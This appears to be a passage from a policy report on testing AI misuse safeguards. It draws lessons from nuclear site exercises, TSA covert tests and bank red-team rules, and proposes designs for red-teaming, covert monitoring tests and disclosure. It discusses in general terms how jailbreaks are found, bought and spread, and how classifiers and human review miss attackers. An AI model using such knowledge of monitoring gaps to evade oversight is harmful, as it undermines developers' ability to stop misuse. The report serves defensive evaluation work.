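GAO's staff watched three inspections at two sites and found several things that could have helped the guards. Sites got 8 to 12 weeks' notice. The attacks usually began soon after the start of an agreed period, so guards could guess roughly when to expect them. During a safety check before one exercise, an employee made gestures that may have revealed the targets. In another inspection, guards could see the attackers taking up positions inside the protected area. The NRC (2013) later described its scenarios as a closely guarded secret, but too little is public to tell whether such leaks have stopped.

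Other problems can favour either side. The sites supplied the controllers, and one site used employee volunteers with no security background. The NRC could not reach a firm conclusion about the exercises there and partly blamed the controllers' training. Laser equipment also malfunctioned, though it was a great improvement on asking participants to judge whether they had hit someone. In one exercise, it showed that guards were wasting ammunition on attackers who were out of range.

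Exercises also pause for safety or to sort out a simulated action, and King's paper acknowledges that these pauses can skew the results. They give both sides time to think, which may matter most to guards who have been surprised. The NRC's staff plan to stop testing some tactics that they can't simulate fairly, such as getting in through narrow unattended openings. Other inspections will have to check whether an attacker could use those tactics.

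The exercise ends when the guards stop the attack. If they always stop it at the fence, inspectors never see how the guards inside would perform and can miss weaknesses there. Industry officials told GAO that the exercises would be more useful if the mock attackers could go on to challenge each layer of defence.

### The 2003 test at Y-12

The Department of Energy runs similar tests at its nuclear weapons sites. One site, the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stores enriched uranium and takes apart old weapons. Live tests there cost between $50,000 and $85,000 each, so the site relied mostly on computer simulations and checked some of them with live tests.

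On 26 June 2003, guards defended Y-12 against four staged attacks. Simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two, but they won all four. The site's manager became suspicious and asked for an investigation, which the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General describes in *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004).

The day before the exercise, two of the guards taking part were allowed to watch simulations of all four attacks. Anyone who had seen the simulations could tell from certain early events which attack was under way. Both guards denied that this had affected what they did or told others to do. The inspector general still concluded that the results were tainted and unreliable.

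The simulations could have been wrong, so four wins alone did not prove cheating. But without the prediction, the manager would have had much less reason to investigate. If the simulations had predicted four wins, the leak might never have come to light.

Investigators interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, several of whom described similar conduct going back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would target and whether there would be a diversion. Guards had parked trucks to use as cover, and managers had replaced poorly prepared guards with better ones. Some guards had put the batteries in their laser equipment backwards or smeared mud or Vaseline over the sensors so they couldn't be "killed".

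The inspector general found this testimony credible but had no documents to support it. Two employees of the guard contractor, Wackenhut, denied leaking information. They pointed out that they trained guards to defend the site's most vulnerable places, which the tests also focused on, so legitimate training could look like a tip-off. That might explain some of the stories about advance knowledge, but it doesn't explain the testimony about Vaseline.

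Wackenhut also helped plan the tests its guards took part in, and its fee depended partly on an evaluation of its performance. The inspector general recommended that the department consider whether one contractor should do both jobs. The 2005 law on power plant exercises requires the NRC to reduce any conflict of interest that could influence the results.

### The 2012 intrusion and the leaked answers

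On 28 July 2012, three peace activists got into Y-12 and reached the outside of its uranium storage building, one of the most sensitive on the site. They arrived without warning, whereas guards in a staged assault know that an attack is coming and have a second force ready to fight it. Guards who would win a gun battle can't protect a building if nobody notices the intruders or responds in time, which is a reason to run unannounced tests as well as scheduled ones.

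The unarmed protesters were still a poor substitute for armed attackers. They did not have to fight anyone, get through the building's walls or carry uranium away. Guards may also respond less urgently to people who look harmless than to gunfire. A large armed group might have been easier to spot, and would have had to prepare without the police noticing. The intrusion showed that the site's security had seriously failed to detect and stop intruders, but not that terrorists could have stolen the uranium. Because it was a single success, it also can't show how often such an intrusion would work.

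The department ordered an inspection of Y-12's security, which began a month later and included a written test of the guards' knowledge. Friedman (2012) investigated how the test was compromised in *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials*. Officials had sent the test in an encrypted email to the company that ran the site, which forwarded it to the guard contractor. According to *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, it eventually reached shift captains and their subordinates, who treated it as a "training aid".

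The document's heading was "Y-12 Protective Force Test Key". Oak Ridge Today reported that the inspector general did not believe the supervisors' claim that they hadn't noticed it. But he could not disprove their claim that nobody had meant to cheat, and the email had not specifically told them to keep the test secret. The department had to postpone and rewrite the test.

The contractor, WSI Oak Ridge, had previously been called Wackenhut. Investigators had warned in 2004 about guards seeing test material in advance, and eight years later the same company's guards got the answers to a test meant to find out why security had failed. The company lost its contract at Y-12.

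### The case for a standard attacker

Despite these failures, the NRC's system has two features that most AI tests lack. First, a written description of the threat holds every plant to the same standard. If each site chose its own attackers, a win might show only that it had chosen weak ones. Second, the NRC uses a dedicated attacking team from outside the plant. Special operations troops advise the team and independently evaluate its performance, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*. This gives inspectors some way to tell whether the guards won through skill or only because the attackers were weak.

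A dedicated team should also be more consistent than local volunteers. GAO found that volunteer controllers' lack of training helped make the results at one site inconclusive, which indirectly supports this. But consistency can make attackers predictable. Staff from other plants attend exercises as observers, and GAO worried that they were learning the NRC's habits before their own inspections.

In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners decided that the agency will stop running these exercises after the current cycle ends in 2028, and will only observe a single exercise that each plant runs for itself. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the NRC's staff had wanted to keep running exercises, with two per inspection, because one can end quickly or test only a single route of attack.

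Until then, plants can write their own scenarios, using targets and routes that the NRC selects. The NRC says it will still review and approve these scenarios, but the staff warned that their quality could vary between plants. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), the memorandum recording the commissioners' decision, also tells the staff to look for any problems when the NRC stops providing the attackers and laser equipment.

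The main argument for the change is that scoring had encouraged plants to care about winning. King's paper attributes a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios to the terms "effective" and "ineffective", even though the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* had stressed years earlier that the exercises were not pass/fail inspections. A plant that loses nothing by failing has less reason to want easy attackers and may look harder for its own weaknesses.

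However, it has less reason to spend $37 million fixing them. Lyman objects that the industry proposed much the same arrangement before September 2001, and that the former Navy SEAL who then led the NRC's exercises dismissed it as rubber-stamping. He also doubts the new system is legal, since the 2005 law requires the Commission itself to conduct the evaluations. Without scores, the reports to Congress will no longer include a yearly count of ineffective exercises, so outsiders will find it harder to check whether plants perform worse under the new system.

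### What carries over to AI

AI developers rarely have an official description of the attacker they must defeat. Clymer and colleagues' novice with less than $30,000 is an assumption made for an example, not a standard that a regulator has set using secret intelligence. A developer can write its own description, but describing a more capable attacker may force it to spend more on safeguards or delay a release. It therefore faces the same temptation as the nuclear industry to describe an attacker it can afford to stop.

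A developer that trains its classifier on the exact questions testers will use also creates a problem much like the leaks at Y-12, where guards saw the plan of attack beforehand. The classifier may block those questions and miss others that are just as dangerous. This can happen without any intention to cheat, and Wackenhut's employees claimed the same about their training sessions.

The comparison doesn't account for how easily jailbreaks can be copied. Every assault on a nuclear plant needs its own attackers and weapons, but thousands of strangers can reuse a shared jailbreak with almost no effort. So although a plant can reasonably prepare for one team of a certain size, an AI developer has to consider everyone who might use a jailbreak found by the most skilled person.

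In other ways, AI tests are less limited than nuclear exercises. Testers can actually attack the safeguard instead of simulating the attack, because they send prompts to the real model and see its answers. The tests are also much cheaper to repeat. One live test at Y-12 cost at least $50,000 in 2003, while AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers used about $330 of queries once the method existed. An AI developer can repeat an automated attack every time it changes its safeguards, whereas a nuclear plant may go three years between inspections.

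## What do unannounced tests find that announced ones miss?

Developers usually protect against misuse with a barrier, such as a classifier, and with staff who are supposed to read flagged conversations, ban accounts and repair weaknesses. An announced test can show whether a tester can get past the barrier, but it is a poor guide to how staff will react to an attack, because they can prepare for the test, as guards at Y-12 apparently did. In an unannounced or covert test, the defenders don't know the attack is a test, so the organiser can also learn whether anyone notices and what they do next.

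### The airport tests disclosed in 2015

In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover teams posing as passengers had got mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. The teams worked for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, whose Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens air travellers. ABC cited officials briefed on the results, and government officials confirmed the figures to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*.

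In one test, a tester set off a metal detector, but the screener who then patted him down missed a fake bomb taped to his back. If only the metal detector had been tested, this would have counted as a success.

Little else about the design is public. The inspector general, John Roth, published a report on covert tests that September, but the detailed results are classified. The tests in that report covered eight airports, and Roth blamed technology, human error and TSA's own procedures, according to The Washington Times (2015). Roth (2015) told Congress that the work met government auditing standards. It is unclear whether the report included the 70 tests in the ABC story. CNN had said in June that a report on the 70 was due later that summer, which suggests that it did, but CNN also said those tests took place at "dozens of airports" rather than eight. Techdirt's *TSA* treats the September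 results as coming from a later round of tests.

If the 70 tests were a random sample, screeners would catch about 1% to 12% of such attempts (95% interval). Real attackers might do worse than the testers. The New American's *TSA Flunks 96 Percent of Undercover Security Tests* reports that John Pistole, then head of TSA, called the department's red teams "super terrorists" in 2013. But Roth said the testers in his September report had no special knowledge or training. If untrained people can get a bomb through a checkpoint, terrorists who have studied the checkpoint probably can too.

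### Why the airports' own tests looked better

TSA staff at each airport also ran covert tests. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) reports that screeners did worse when a contractor repeated some of these tests in 2015. TSA concluded that the airports' results had probably overstated screeners' performance, partly because local staff had trouble keeping the tests secret.

TSA then began sending teams from headquarters to repeat some of the local tests. GAO analysed more than 15,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and the first half of 2018. In each of three six-month periods, checkpoint screeners caught a smaller share of items when headquarters ran the tests, and the gap exceeded TSA's limit for reliable results. The detection rates are classified.

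GAO's staff also learned how screeners might have recognized local tests. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during the tests. At another, a screener said colleagues often knew about a test because officials hid the items in the same bag every time. Screeners passed every local test that GAO watched but failed many of those run by headquarters.

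For checked baggage, the local and headquarters results were close enough to meet TSA's standard. One likely reason is that machines scan checked bags and raise the alarm automatically. If so, secrecy matters most when a person has to notice something. The same should be true of AI safeguards, because announcing a test doesn't change how a classifier works but may change how staff read flagged conversations.

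Another TSA office, Inspection, was better at keeping its tests secret. Its testers told the airport's security director only shortly before they began. They tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round, because they could not reliably stop the news from spreading.

### Realistic threats and slow repairs

Keeping a test secret makes the defenders' behaviour more realistic, but not the attack. The office in charge of the airports' tests chose its scenarios mainly by professional judgement and did not consult intelligence agencies. TSA's 2016 risk assessment included 20 scenarios for attacks through the faster lanes for pre-approved passengers, but only one of the office's 30 test scenarios for the following year used those lanes. TSA's Inspection office did use current intelligence.

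TSA was often slow to fix vulnerabilities. Inspection had reported nine to a new TSA process for fixing them, and by September 2018 TSA had closed only one, two years after Inspection reported it. Three others had gone four to seven months without anyone in charge of them. TSA later added deadlines to the process, according to GAO.

Some tests did lead to changes. After analysing covert test results in early 2016, TSA developed a procedure in which passengers take electronics larger than a mobile phone out of their carry-on bags. TSA adopted it nationwide after a trial at numerous airports showed that it improved detection.

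TSA reviewed its testing programme and found the results from both local and headquarters teams too unreliable for national analysis, according to the online record for GAO's *Aviation Security*. TSA introduced a replacement in March 2020.

### How regulators arrange covert attacks on banks

The Bank of England and other UK regulators have used covert tests called CBEST on important financial firms since 2014. The Netherlands followed in 2016 with TIBER (Carnegie Endowment, 2019), and the European Central Bank (ECB) published an EU-wide version, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, makes such tests compulsory for selected financial firms, normally at least every three years, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025).

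The detailed rules for the Act's tests are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025). A test has four main stages:

1. The bank sets up a small control team to manage the test. The bank's top management, the authority, the testers and an intelligence provider also know about it, but the staff who defend the bank's systems do not.
2. The intelligence provider, always an outside firm, studies who might attack this bank and how. This usually takes about four weeks.
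3. The testers imitate those attackers on the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks, trying to reach targets agreed in advance.
4. The testers and defenders replay the attack together and discuss what each side did.

The Commission's reason for secrecy is that security staff who knew about a test would probably be more alert than usual. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so the bank can still learn how it would deal with an intruder. Nuclear exercises that end when guards stop the attackers at the fence don't provide this information.

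### What the bank tests find and cost

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 tests in which testers used 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per test. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of tactics that failed. Many of the weaknesses involved people and procedures. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling, and some employees kept passwords in spreadsheets or shared folders. Poorly adjusted monitoring made firms less able to detect attacks early.

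The firms had also rated their own handling of threat intelligence, and their average scores were above their targets. Most gave themselves the highest marks for day-to-day operations, which include detecting and analysing threats. The self-assessment and the attacks did not measure exactly the same thing, but the contrast suggests that a firm can have good procedures on paper and still miss an intruder.

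These tests are expensive. BAUER GROUP's *RTS (EU) 2025/1190*, a company's guide to the rules, puts the cost of a typical test at €150,000–500,000 and its length at 9–14 months. It gives no source, so these figures are only a rough indication. Attacking live systems can also crash them or expose data, so the Commission requires the control team to assess these risks beforehand and review them throughout the test.

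The tests can also miss the methods of attackers who stay hidden, because they copy attackers that intelligence providers already know about. The security firm Improsec, writing about the Danish version of TIBER, points out that providers know about attackers mainly because those attackers made mistakes. Improsec accepts that this matters less for attackers such as ransomware gangs, who don't always need to hide.

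An AI developer would have the same problem. Much of what it knows about misuse comes from accounts it has caught, so a test that copied those accounts would mostly use methods its monitoring has detected at least once. The developer would need to add methods from other sources, such as investigations of break-ins at other companies.

### What a covert AI test could examine

One purpose of Anthropic's current bounty is to test how well its monitoring systems detect vulnerabilities. The bounty can show whether automated monitoring flags a jailbreak, but not whether staff would take the same conversation seriously from a stranger, because the company can recognise participants' accounts. The bounty's published terms don't mention any covert trial.

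In a covert test, testers would use ordinary accounts, and only a small control team would know which accounts were theirs. The table compares what a developer could learn from each kind of test.

| Part of the response | Announced test | Covert test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flags | Whether the system flags the conversation | Much the same |
| Review of flagged conversations | Whether staff recognise an attack they are expecting | Whether they pick it out from other flagged conversations, and how quickly |
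| Account bans | How long a tester takes to get round a ban, if the developer measures this separately | Whether staff ban the account, and when |
| Detection across accounts | Very little if testers use registered accounts | Whether staff discover that several accounts belong to one attacker |
| Repairs | How long a repair takes after a tester reports a jailbreak | How long it takes when nobody reports one |

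The human steps matter because flagged attackers can continue if staff don't recognise them as serious or don't ban all their accounts. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of attackers, staff recognise half of those as serious, and in 40% of the serious cases they find and ban all the attacker's accounts. The developer then shuts out only 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 18% of attackers, but an announced test that checked only the flags would give 90%.

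Unannounced tests can also show how long staff normally take to ban an account, since they may act faster when they expect a test. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case can use three answers a day. If staff normally take six days to ban an account but only one when they expect a test, a novice who needs 30 answers would normally get 18 before the ban, but only three during an announced test.

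A covert AI test could be much cheaper than a bank test, because testers need only ordinary accounts and don't have to break into a company's network, so the developer could repeat it many times. If staff caught all ten covert testers, the true share they miss could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If they caught all 60, the upper limit would be about 5%. These limits assume the tests are independent, and 60 copies of the same attack would provide much less information.

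### Objections to covert tests of AI monitoring

Covert tests could harm real users, mainly by leading staff to overreact. Staff might ban innocent customers whose accounts resemble the testers', or tighten a classifier until it blocks legitimate research. Crashes are less of a concern than in tests on banks, because sending prompts to a model is unlikely to crash it. The Commission's rules for banks require staff to tell the control team when they detect a test, so that the team can stop the response from escalating. An AI developer could do the same, but its control team would have to watch closely enough to step in before customers lost access.

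Legal limits are harder to avoid. A developer can let testers break its own terms of use, but it can't authorise them to pay with stolen cards or use a customer's access key without permission. It could instead give them substitutes, such as a pool of accounts to stand in for stolen ones. The test would then show whether staff detect such accounts, but not how hard real accounts are to steal. The control team would also need to intervene before staff reported a tester to the police. TSA avoids a similar problem by telling local police before its tests begin.

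Investigating testers also takes staff time. If each test took 15 hours, 20 tests would take 300. Some of that time is useful practice, but missing a real attacker in the meantime would be a serious problem.

Frequent tests could also teach staff to treat real attacks as drills. Suppose that each year a developer sees two real attempts to get help with a biological weapon and runs 20 covert tests. About 91% of the apparent attempts would then be tests, and staff might assume that the next one was too. This limits how many tests a developer can usefully run, even though each one costs little. Sixty tests a year would give a much better estimate of how many attackers staff miss, but could also cause staff to miss more of them.

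A covert test can measure how well staff detect and respond to an attack, but not how many attackers the threat of arrest deters, because the testers don't fear punishment.

These are good reasons to limit covert tests and supervise them carefully, but weaker reasons to avoid them entirely, especially if a developer's safety case depends on staff noticing misuse and banning the people responsible. Without a covert test, the developer has to judge how staff respond to misuse by looking at real cases, which exclude every attacker the staff missed, or at exercises the staff knew about.

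The developer would also have to decide who runs the tests. The airports' experience suggests that people who work alongside the defenders may give the test away, even if they don't mean to. Under the EU's Act, banks classified as significant must always use outside testers. Some other financial firms may use their own employees, but must use outsiders for at least every third test. Outside testers would be less likely to leak an AI developer's test plans to its staff, though they might learn sensitive details of its monitoring.

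## How can a test be designed so that its result applies to real attackers?

A developer who wants a test's result to apply to real attackers has to decide who should test, what they may use and how long they should keep trying. Existing standards leave most of these decisions to the developer.

### What current standards require

The AI Security Institute recommends five steps in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. A developer states its requirements and the attackers it has in mind, lists its safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. Outsiders should either gather the evidence or check it. The principles are voluntary, but they influenced Clymer and colleagues, who took many of their rules for testers from the evidence-gathering step.

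The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) links testing to attackers more directly. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must evaluate models with methods that match the abilities of people who might misuse them, such as giving the model tools, extra training and more computing time. These methods show what a model can do, so a company could follow them closely and still learn little about how well its safeguards resist attack.

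The code also requires qualified outside evaluators, unless the model has already been shown to be comparably safe or the company can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the access these evaluators should get, which can include the model's internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards. Testing that version shows how dangerous a successful jailbreak could be, but doesn't measure how hard one is to find.

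Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has become less specific about the attackers that tests should represent. Version 2.2 (2025) required red teaming to show that attackers "with realistic access levels and resources" were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. A footnote did not specify the number of hours, the level of access or the pass mark, partly because they would depend on how quickly the company could respond to jailbreaks. The main text of version 3.4 (2026) no longer contains this requirement. Anthropic now plans to keep assessing jailbreaks through red teaming, bounties and threat intelligence, and to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers, a standard based on an older safeguard rather than on an attacker.

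The new version of Anthropic's policy does recommend that every leading developer make a strong case that its models are hard to jailbreak reliably and sustainably. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 mainly because risk depends on all leading developers, so a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. This gives Anthropic a reason not to promise more safety than competitors provide, but little reason to stop specifying what testers should have.

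OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes the safeguards the company expects to need and how it will confirm they are sufficient. OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so the framework's requirements may change.

### A written profile of each attacker

Testers need a description of the attacker they are trying to match. Microsoft's red team includes an "actor" in its model of every threat, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* defines the actor as the person or people the testers are emulating. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) similarly argues that red teams should base their priorities on realistic threats to a particular product, not on abstract safety frameworks.

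Existing descriptions of people who might seek chemical or biological weapons differ a lot:

| | Clymer and colleagues' novice | Anthropic's lower threshold | Anthropic's higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific skill | Little or no relevant experience | A basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Support from recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| Money | Less than $30,000 | Not specified | Millions of dollars, for example |
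| Time | More than two weeks for each attempt | Not specified | Not specified |
| Skill at jailbreaking | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

A safeguard may delay the novice long enough but not a biology graduate, who needs fewer answers and can spot more of the wrong ones. None of these definitions covers skill at jailbreaking or access to stolen accounts, although both strongly affect how long evasion takes. A full profile would include both, along with the languages the attacker speaks, the other AI models they can use, and the methods of attack that testers should try. UK AISI published a case study in November 2026 on how the choice of attack policy can make tests of monitoring systems misleading.

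A profile should also list the attackers it leaves out and explain why. Anthropic's 2025 policy did this for people who might steal its models. It covered terrorists, criminal hackers and corporate spies, but left out about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. Anthropic said further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase those groups' ability to do harm. Readers can then dispute that reason or ask to see the testing.

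Writing an attacker profile might take a few experts several weeks, which is little work compared with the testing it requires. The main weakness is that a developer can choose an attacker it already knows it can stop, as critics accused the nuclear industry of trying to do. An outside body could reduce this problem by approving the profile before testing starts.

### Separate groups of specialists and novices

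A developer can learn more by having specialists search for new jailbreaks and novices try to use the ones the specialists find. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe instead pools the results of contractors and bounty entrants.

Suppose specialists need 200 hours to find a jailbreak, and the developer then gives written instructions for it to 20 novices. If 15 of them get it to work within an hour, the safeguard would offer little protection once somebody published the jailbreak. If only two succeed in a week, publishing it would be much less serious. A pooled average would not show this difference.

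Adding novices costs relatively little. Twenty novices working 40 hours each at $25 an hour would cost $20,000, compared with $40,000 for 200 hours of a specialist's time at $200 an hour. The developer would need new novices for each round, because people who have practised for weeks are no longer novices. The remaining weakness is motivation, because someone paid by the hour may give up on a confusing jailbreak long before a committed attacker would.

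### Pairing a jailbreaker with a scientist

Some attackers understand both the science and the model, but few individual testers do. The American digital rights group CDT (2024) asked the US AI Safety Institute to advise developers to include subject experts in their red teams. It also suggested teaching red teams common ways to bypass safeguards. A developer can go further by pairing subject experts with jailbreaking experts and measuring what the pairing adds.

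Suppose a jailbreaker and a scientist work separately on the same 20 requests for 40 hours each. The jailbreaker gets nine answered and the scientist gets six, which makes 12 different requests between them. Another jailbreaker and scientist work together on those 20 requests, also for 40 hours each, and get 17 answered. At least five of the 17 are requests that neither person working alone got answered. The developer would need to compare several pairs to be sure that the second pair weren't simply better testers.

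Pairs cost more because qualified scientists are expensive and the developer has to vet them carefully. It would be paying them to practise getting weapons information out of a model. Harmless substitute questions reduce this risk but make the test less realistic. A pair also covers only one scientist's field, so a virologist may be no better than the jailbreaker at recognising a useful answer about toxins.

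### A budget for existing jailbreaks

Clymer and colleagues let testers spend money on black markets and crowd-work platforms. To represent a novice attacker with just under $30,000, each tester would need a budget of about that size. If the developer gave this budget to only half the testers, comparing the two halves would show how much of the safeguard's strength depends on attackers having to find their own jailbreaks.

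This design could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars for a team of 20, plus legal advice. Some of the money would go to criminals and might encourage them to produce more jailbreaks. An unsuccessful search also proves little, because the best jailbreaks may circulate only among people who trust each other.

Clymer and colleagues describe another design that could partly replace buying jailbreaks from criminals. When a tester finds a jailbreak, the developer edits it into several variations and gives each one to a different tester. The developer records how many requests each tester can get answered before repairs stop the variation from working. Clymer and colleagues propose this as a way to measure how well repairs work when testers rarely find jailbreaks, but it also imitates what happens when a jailbreak spreads and people adapt it. The developer's edits may be less inventive than those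 of thousands of strangers, so the repairs could look more effective than they are.

### Testing that continues after release

A test before release can't include jailbreaks that people invent later. Clymer and colleagues' developer deals with this through three policies:

1. It tests the model before release, and releases it only if the estimated risk is below the threshold.
2. It keeps testing for as long as the model is in use, and gives testers months to search.
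3. If a test predicts that risk will exceed the threshold, it improves the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary, but they checked it with their simulation of a universal jailbreak appearing after release. The program draws random start dates for attackers' attempts. Until the jailbreak appears, each attacker's chance of success rises at the slow rate that the safeguards allow. On the day it appears, the program calculates how long an attacker with an unrestricted model would have needed to reach the same chance of success, and the attacker continues from that point at the faster rate. The program then calculates the expected number of successes on each day, allowing for attackers who have given up, and averages many runs.

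The three months of warning depend on the example inputs, and other inputs give much less. In the invented example from earlier in this report, a project took 30 days with an unrestricted model and 90 days with safeguards. If the safeguards slow every part of the project equally, an attacker on day 60 has done two thirds of the work. When the jailbreak appears that day, they need only ten more days instead of the 30 they would have needed with the safeguards. Everyone who started in the 90 days before the jailbreak and doesn't give up will finish within 30 days of it.

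If attackers still give up after 60 days on average, about five times as many attempts succeed in the first month after the jailbreak as in an ordinary month. The rate then settles at about 2.7 times its old level. A developer that took the full month to respond would act only after the worst of the surge had passed. The developer should therefore run the simulation with its own estimates before choosing a response period, and include the attempts already under way.

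### What a standing programme involves

Continuous testing requires a permanent process for handling what testers find. AISI worked with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on *From bugs to bypasses* (2025), which examines how far methods for reporting software flaws can be adapted to AI safeguards. Software companies that take such reports all year need staff to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, arrange a repair and confirm that the repair works. If a developer received 40 jailbreak reports a month and each took four hours to check, checking them would be a full-time job for one person.

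Developers also need to plan repairs. Anthropic (2026) reproduces its non-binding plans from October 2024 to retrain classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks and test them again. If it couldn't repair a weakness immediately, it would change the model's instructions in the meantime and have people review the difficult cases. Clymer and colleagues recommend practising such responses before release, which would also show whether a month is realistic.

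Some developers may prefer to test every few months because it is cheaper, but they would then have to estimate how risk changes between tests. Clymer and colleagues think this is hard enough to make continuous testing the better choice. Public reports can also lag behind new jailbreaks. Anthropic publishes reports on its models' risks every three to six months, and its policy requires earlier updates for certain new models but not for new jailbreaks. The company can respond to a jailbreak sooner, but outsiders may not learn about it for months.

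The main weakness of a standing programme is that testers' effort can fade without anyone noticing. Six months without a jailbreak means little if nobody has tried since the second month, so the developer should record testers' hours every week.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

Testers will probably miss something however long they work, but a method called capture–recapture can estimate how much. Biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

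Suppose two teams separately test the same safeguard. The first finds eight flaws and the second finds six, with four in common. The first team therefore found four of the second team's six flaws, or two thirds. If the second team's flaws are typical of all the flaws, the first team also found about two thirds of the total, *N*:

8 / N = 4 / 6, so N = 8 × 6 / 4 = 12.

The teams know of 8 + 6 − 4 = 10 different flaws, so about two of the estimated 12 remain to be found. The estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small. If the teams had found one fewer flaw in common, it would have been 16.

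The larger problem is that some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose the safeguard has 44 flaws. Four are so easy that every team finds them. The first team has a 10% chance of finding each of the other 40, and the second team has a 5% chance. On average, the first team finds 4 + 4 = 8 flaws and the second finds 4 + 2 = 6. The expected number in common is 4.2, because the two teams will rarely find the same hard flaw. These counts are almost the same as in the result above, but about 34 flaws remain unfound instead of two.

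The estimate is too low because the flaws both teams find are almost all easy ones, which makes each team look more thorough than it is. It is also too low when both teams learned their methods from the same websites. If the teams deliberately divide up the work, the estimate is too high, because their findings overlap little even if together they have found nearly everything. Most testers share some methods and start with the easy flaws, so a developer should usually treat the estimate as a minimum.

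The method also requires a rule for deciding when two jailbreaks exploit the same flaw. In Gray Swan's late-2025 contest, one entrant's family of attacks succeeded 63 times. Counting each success as a separate flaw would greatly reduce the apparent overlap between teams and inflate the estimate. Both teams also have to attack the same preserved version, because the second team can't find a flaw that the developer repaired after the first team's test.

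Even if the total is unreliable, the overlap can show which group searches better. One of the measures in Anthropic's 2026 policy for models that can automate AI research is a plan to make its internal red team better at finding potential jailbreaks than all its bounty participants combined. Suppose bounty participants find 50 jailbreaks and the internal team finds 60, with 45 in common. The internal team has then found 90% of the participants' jailbreaks, and the participants have found 75% of the internal team's. This would be good evidence that Anthropic had met its goal, but the goal only compares two groups of testers, and attackers could still know of jailbreaks that neither group found.

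### Planting known weaknesses

A developer can also measure how well testers search by planting weaknesses in a private copy of the system and giving it to testers who don't know what those weaknesses are. If the testers find most of the planted weaknesses but no others, that is some evidence that the system has few others, but finding no others isn't evidence of this if they also miss almost all of the planted ones.

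Suppose a developer plants ten weaknesses, and testers find seven of them along with 14 real ones. If planted and real weaknesses are equally hard to find, the testers also found about 70% of the real ones, so the system has about 14 / 0.7 = 20 real weaknesses, of which about six are still unfound. With only ten planted, the 95% confidence interval for the share that testers find runs from about 35% to 93%, so the real total could be between about 15 and 40.

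| | Capture–recapture | Planted weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Testers needed | At least two separate teams | One team |
| If testers find no real flaws | Gives no estimate | Still shows how well they search |
| Main extra cost | A second team | A private copy and realistic weaknesses |
| Most likely error | Too few remaining flaws, because both teams find the easy ones | Too few remaining flaws, if the planted ones are too easy |

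Invented weaknesses are likely to be too easy to find, because the person who plants them has to think of them first. A developer could instead undo past repairs in a copy of the real system, so that old jailbreaks work on it again. The developer would know roughly how long each jailbreak originally took to find, and could include some that took two hours and others that took 200. Testers who had seen the old jailbreaks couldn't take part. Testers who find all the 200-hour weaknesses may still miss one that takes 2,000 hours. The developer would also have to keep the weakened copy from the public.

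### What a report should disclose

These designs help outsiders only if the developer publishes enough information for them to compare the testers with a particular attacker. The table lists the minimum information needed, using an invented test of biology safeguards as an example.

| What to disclose | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The attacker, and who is left out | A novice with $30,000 and six months; trained scientists are left out |
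| Each group of testers, with its skills and hours | Ten professional jailbreakers for 200 hours each, and 20 novices for 40 hours each |
| Differences between testers' and attackers' conditions | Testers saw the questions and their scores, but could not use stolen accounts |
| Access to existing jailbreaks | Testers had $30,000 to spend and bought two jailbreaks, neither of which worked |
| The version, the requests and the pass mark | The version of 3 March, with 40 requests and a pass mark of 30 answers from one jailbreak |
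| All results, including partial ones | Nobody passed; the best jailbreak got 11 answers |
| How well the testers search | They found eight of ten planted weaknesses |
| Testing and changes since | Weekly tests until June, none since, and new classifiers in July |

Developers will need to withhold some details, such as the dangerous questions and the jailbreak that got 11 answers. Anthropic's 2026 policy has a sensible rule for its risk reports, which is to disclose that each redaction exists and try to give a brief reason. Readers can then tell whether the developer withheld something or never tested it.

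A reader of the invented entries could conclude that the safeguard was probably strong in the spring against a novice who used ordinary accounts. The test doesn't cover a biology graduate, or a novice with a supply of stolen accounts, which the testers didn't have. By August, the result is only weak evidence about any attacker, because the developer replaced the classifiers after the last test.
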